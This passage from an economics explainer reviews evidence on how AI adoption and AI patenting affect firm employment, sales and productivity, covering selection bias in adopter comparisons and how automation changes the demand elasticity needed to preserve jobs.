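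Morse and Nain studied American listed companies outside the technology sector and looked for patents that cited earlier AI patents. One such patent covers a surgical device that uses AI to magnify the area a surgeon is working on. They classified a patent as a process innovation if more than half of its legal claims described a process, and otherwise as a product innovation.

Employment grew after both product and process patents. Sales and profits began to grow within a year of product patents, but only from the third year after process patents. Morse and Nain suggest that new processes lead to growth by making later products possible. This would also explain why AI-citing patents brought no reliable gain in productivity, since a process that helps a firm make something new need not reduce the labour needed to make its existing products.

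The overall effect was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of a firm's patents that cited AI was associated with about 0.23% more employment per year over five years. Because growing firms may patent more, the researchers also used AI patents from nearby universities and government laboratories to predict each firm's own. The estimated effect was then about ten times as large. Both estimates are positive, but they differ so much that the size of the effect is uncertain.

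These results may not apply to a bank that gives its clerks a chatbot. The patents go back to 1979, so many draw on older kinds of AI. Also, a company that patents a process has invented it rather than bought it. When Morse and Nain separated patents for automation, which are closer to the bank's case, the link between AI and job growth was weaker and less consistent.

In a survey by Baslandze and colleagues, executives also reported productivity gains from AI. These gains were closely associated with innovation and higher demand, so a rise in sales per worker does not necessarily mean that a firm has automated its existing work.

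### Companies that develop AI

The evidence suggests modest job gains at companies that develop AI. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz report that Damioli, Van Roy, Vértesy and Vivarelli (2024) found a moderate positive effect on employment at companies that patent AI technologies. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz doubt that these gains could make up for large losses at companies that use AI, because hiring data scientists would hardly compensate for jobs lost to robots in factories. But they also note that researchers have yet to compare the number of jobs gained at developers with the number lost at users.

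A firm's spending on AI limits how many jobs it can support at AI developers. At $34 a month per employee, a firm with 100 staff pays about $40,000 a year. Even if all of that became wages for people who earn $100,000, it would support 0.4 jobs. If AI let the firm manage with one person fewer, the work created at the developer would replace less than half of the lost job. The two thirds of adopters that spent less paid under $3 a month per employee on average, which would support about 0.03 jobs for a firm of the same size.

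Most firms do pay for AI this way. A column on the Baslandze survey, published by the Japanese research institute RIETI, reports that most adopters rent AI from outside providers instead of building their own. Developers may currently support more jobs than these payments alone could fund, because investors are also paying for research and for building data centres. But investors will eventually expect customers to cover those costs.

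### Are growing firms simply more likely to adopt AI?

The American spending data show how much the choice of comparison group matters. The table compares employment at adopters with employment at two groups of other firms over the two years after adoption.

| Adopters | Compared with firms that never adopted | Compared with firms that adopted later |
|---|---|---|
| Lower spending | +6.5% | −0.6% |
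| Heavy spending | +12.6% | +10.2% |

Adopters were growing faster than non-adopters before they adopted. In the previous year, employment had grown by 8.9% at the typical heavy spender, compared with 1.6% at the typical firm that never adopted. Comparing adopters with firms that would soon adopt removes much of this difference. For lower spenders, the apparent gain disappears.

For heavy spenders, most of the gain remains, but AI may not explain all of it. A company that has just raised money from investors may start buying AI and hiring people in the same month, while a similar company that has not yet found investors does neither. Kharazian and colleagues also found that the two groups' employment differed significantly in three of the 11 pre-adoption months they checked. The 10.2% gain is therefore better read as an upper estimate of AI's effect.

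Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) addressed selection differently in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, using data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. They predicted whether a European firm would adopt AI from the adoption rate among similar American firms, so the firm's own good year could not drive the result. AI raised labour productivity by 4% and did not reduce employment, so output must have grown by about 4% as well. This is much more favourable than executives expect. The method cannot separate the effect of AI from growth that similar European and American firms shared for other reasons.

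Selection, in which firms that already expect to grow are the ones that adopt AI, probably explains most of the job growth at ordinary adopters, since the gain disappears in better comparisons. It also explains an unknown part of the growth at heavy spenders. It cannot easily explain the shortfall in Denmark, because adoption by firms that expect to grow would make the employment effect look more positive. If the Danish estimate is wrong, the more likely reasons are a misleading trend or a strategy of staying small among adopters.

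### When AI can also do the new work

The argument that process innovation cuts jobs can fail in three ways, but each depends on people being needed for at least some of the work that remains or that the innovation creates. AI could weaken all three if it became able to do that work too.

Saving inputs other than labor protects jobs if η, the price elasticity of demand, is greater than σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and those inputs. AI that can do a wide range of human work raises σ because it makes people easier to replace with machines. A factory that gets more out of its computers might then employ fewer people, whereas before it would have needed more staff to work alongside them.

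Lower prices also do less to offset job losses as each unit takes less labour to produce. Suppose wages are 60% of a firm's costs, AI is free, the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, and the other inputs per unit stay the same.

| Fall in labour requirement | Output needed to keep all jobs | Fall in price | η needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 6% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2 times | 30% | 1.9 |
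| 90% | 10 times | 54% | 3.0 |
| 99% | 100 times | 59% | 5.1 |

The price cannot fall by more than 60%, because other costs remain, but the output needed to keep everyone employed grows without limit as AI does more of the work. If AI did all the work, no increase in sales would save any jobs. Before that point, tasks that still need people can slow the process, as code review has done in software.

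Jobs making AI are no safer, because AI companies, like machine makers, can automate their own work. A company whose AI systems write its software and test its models can sell more without hiring in proportion.

Existing studies do not test these possibilities well. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and the firm data end in late 2025 or early 2026. The studies mostly measure the effect of AI that helps people with part of their work.

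AI could also reduce the number of jobs that new products create, and the usual surveys might not show this at first. Estimates of β from those surveys have mostly been close to one. If AI halved the labour needed to produce both new and old products, β would still be one, but each euro of new sales would support only half as many jobs as before. In the Harrison model, the loss would appear mainly in the general productivity trend, where it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary efficiency gains.
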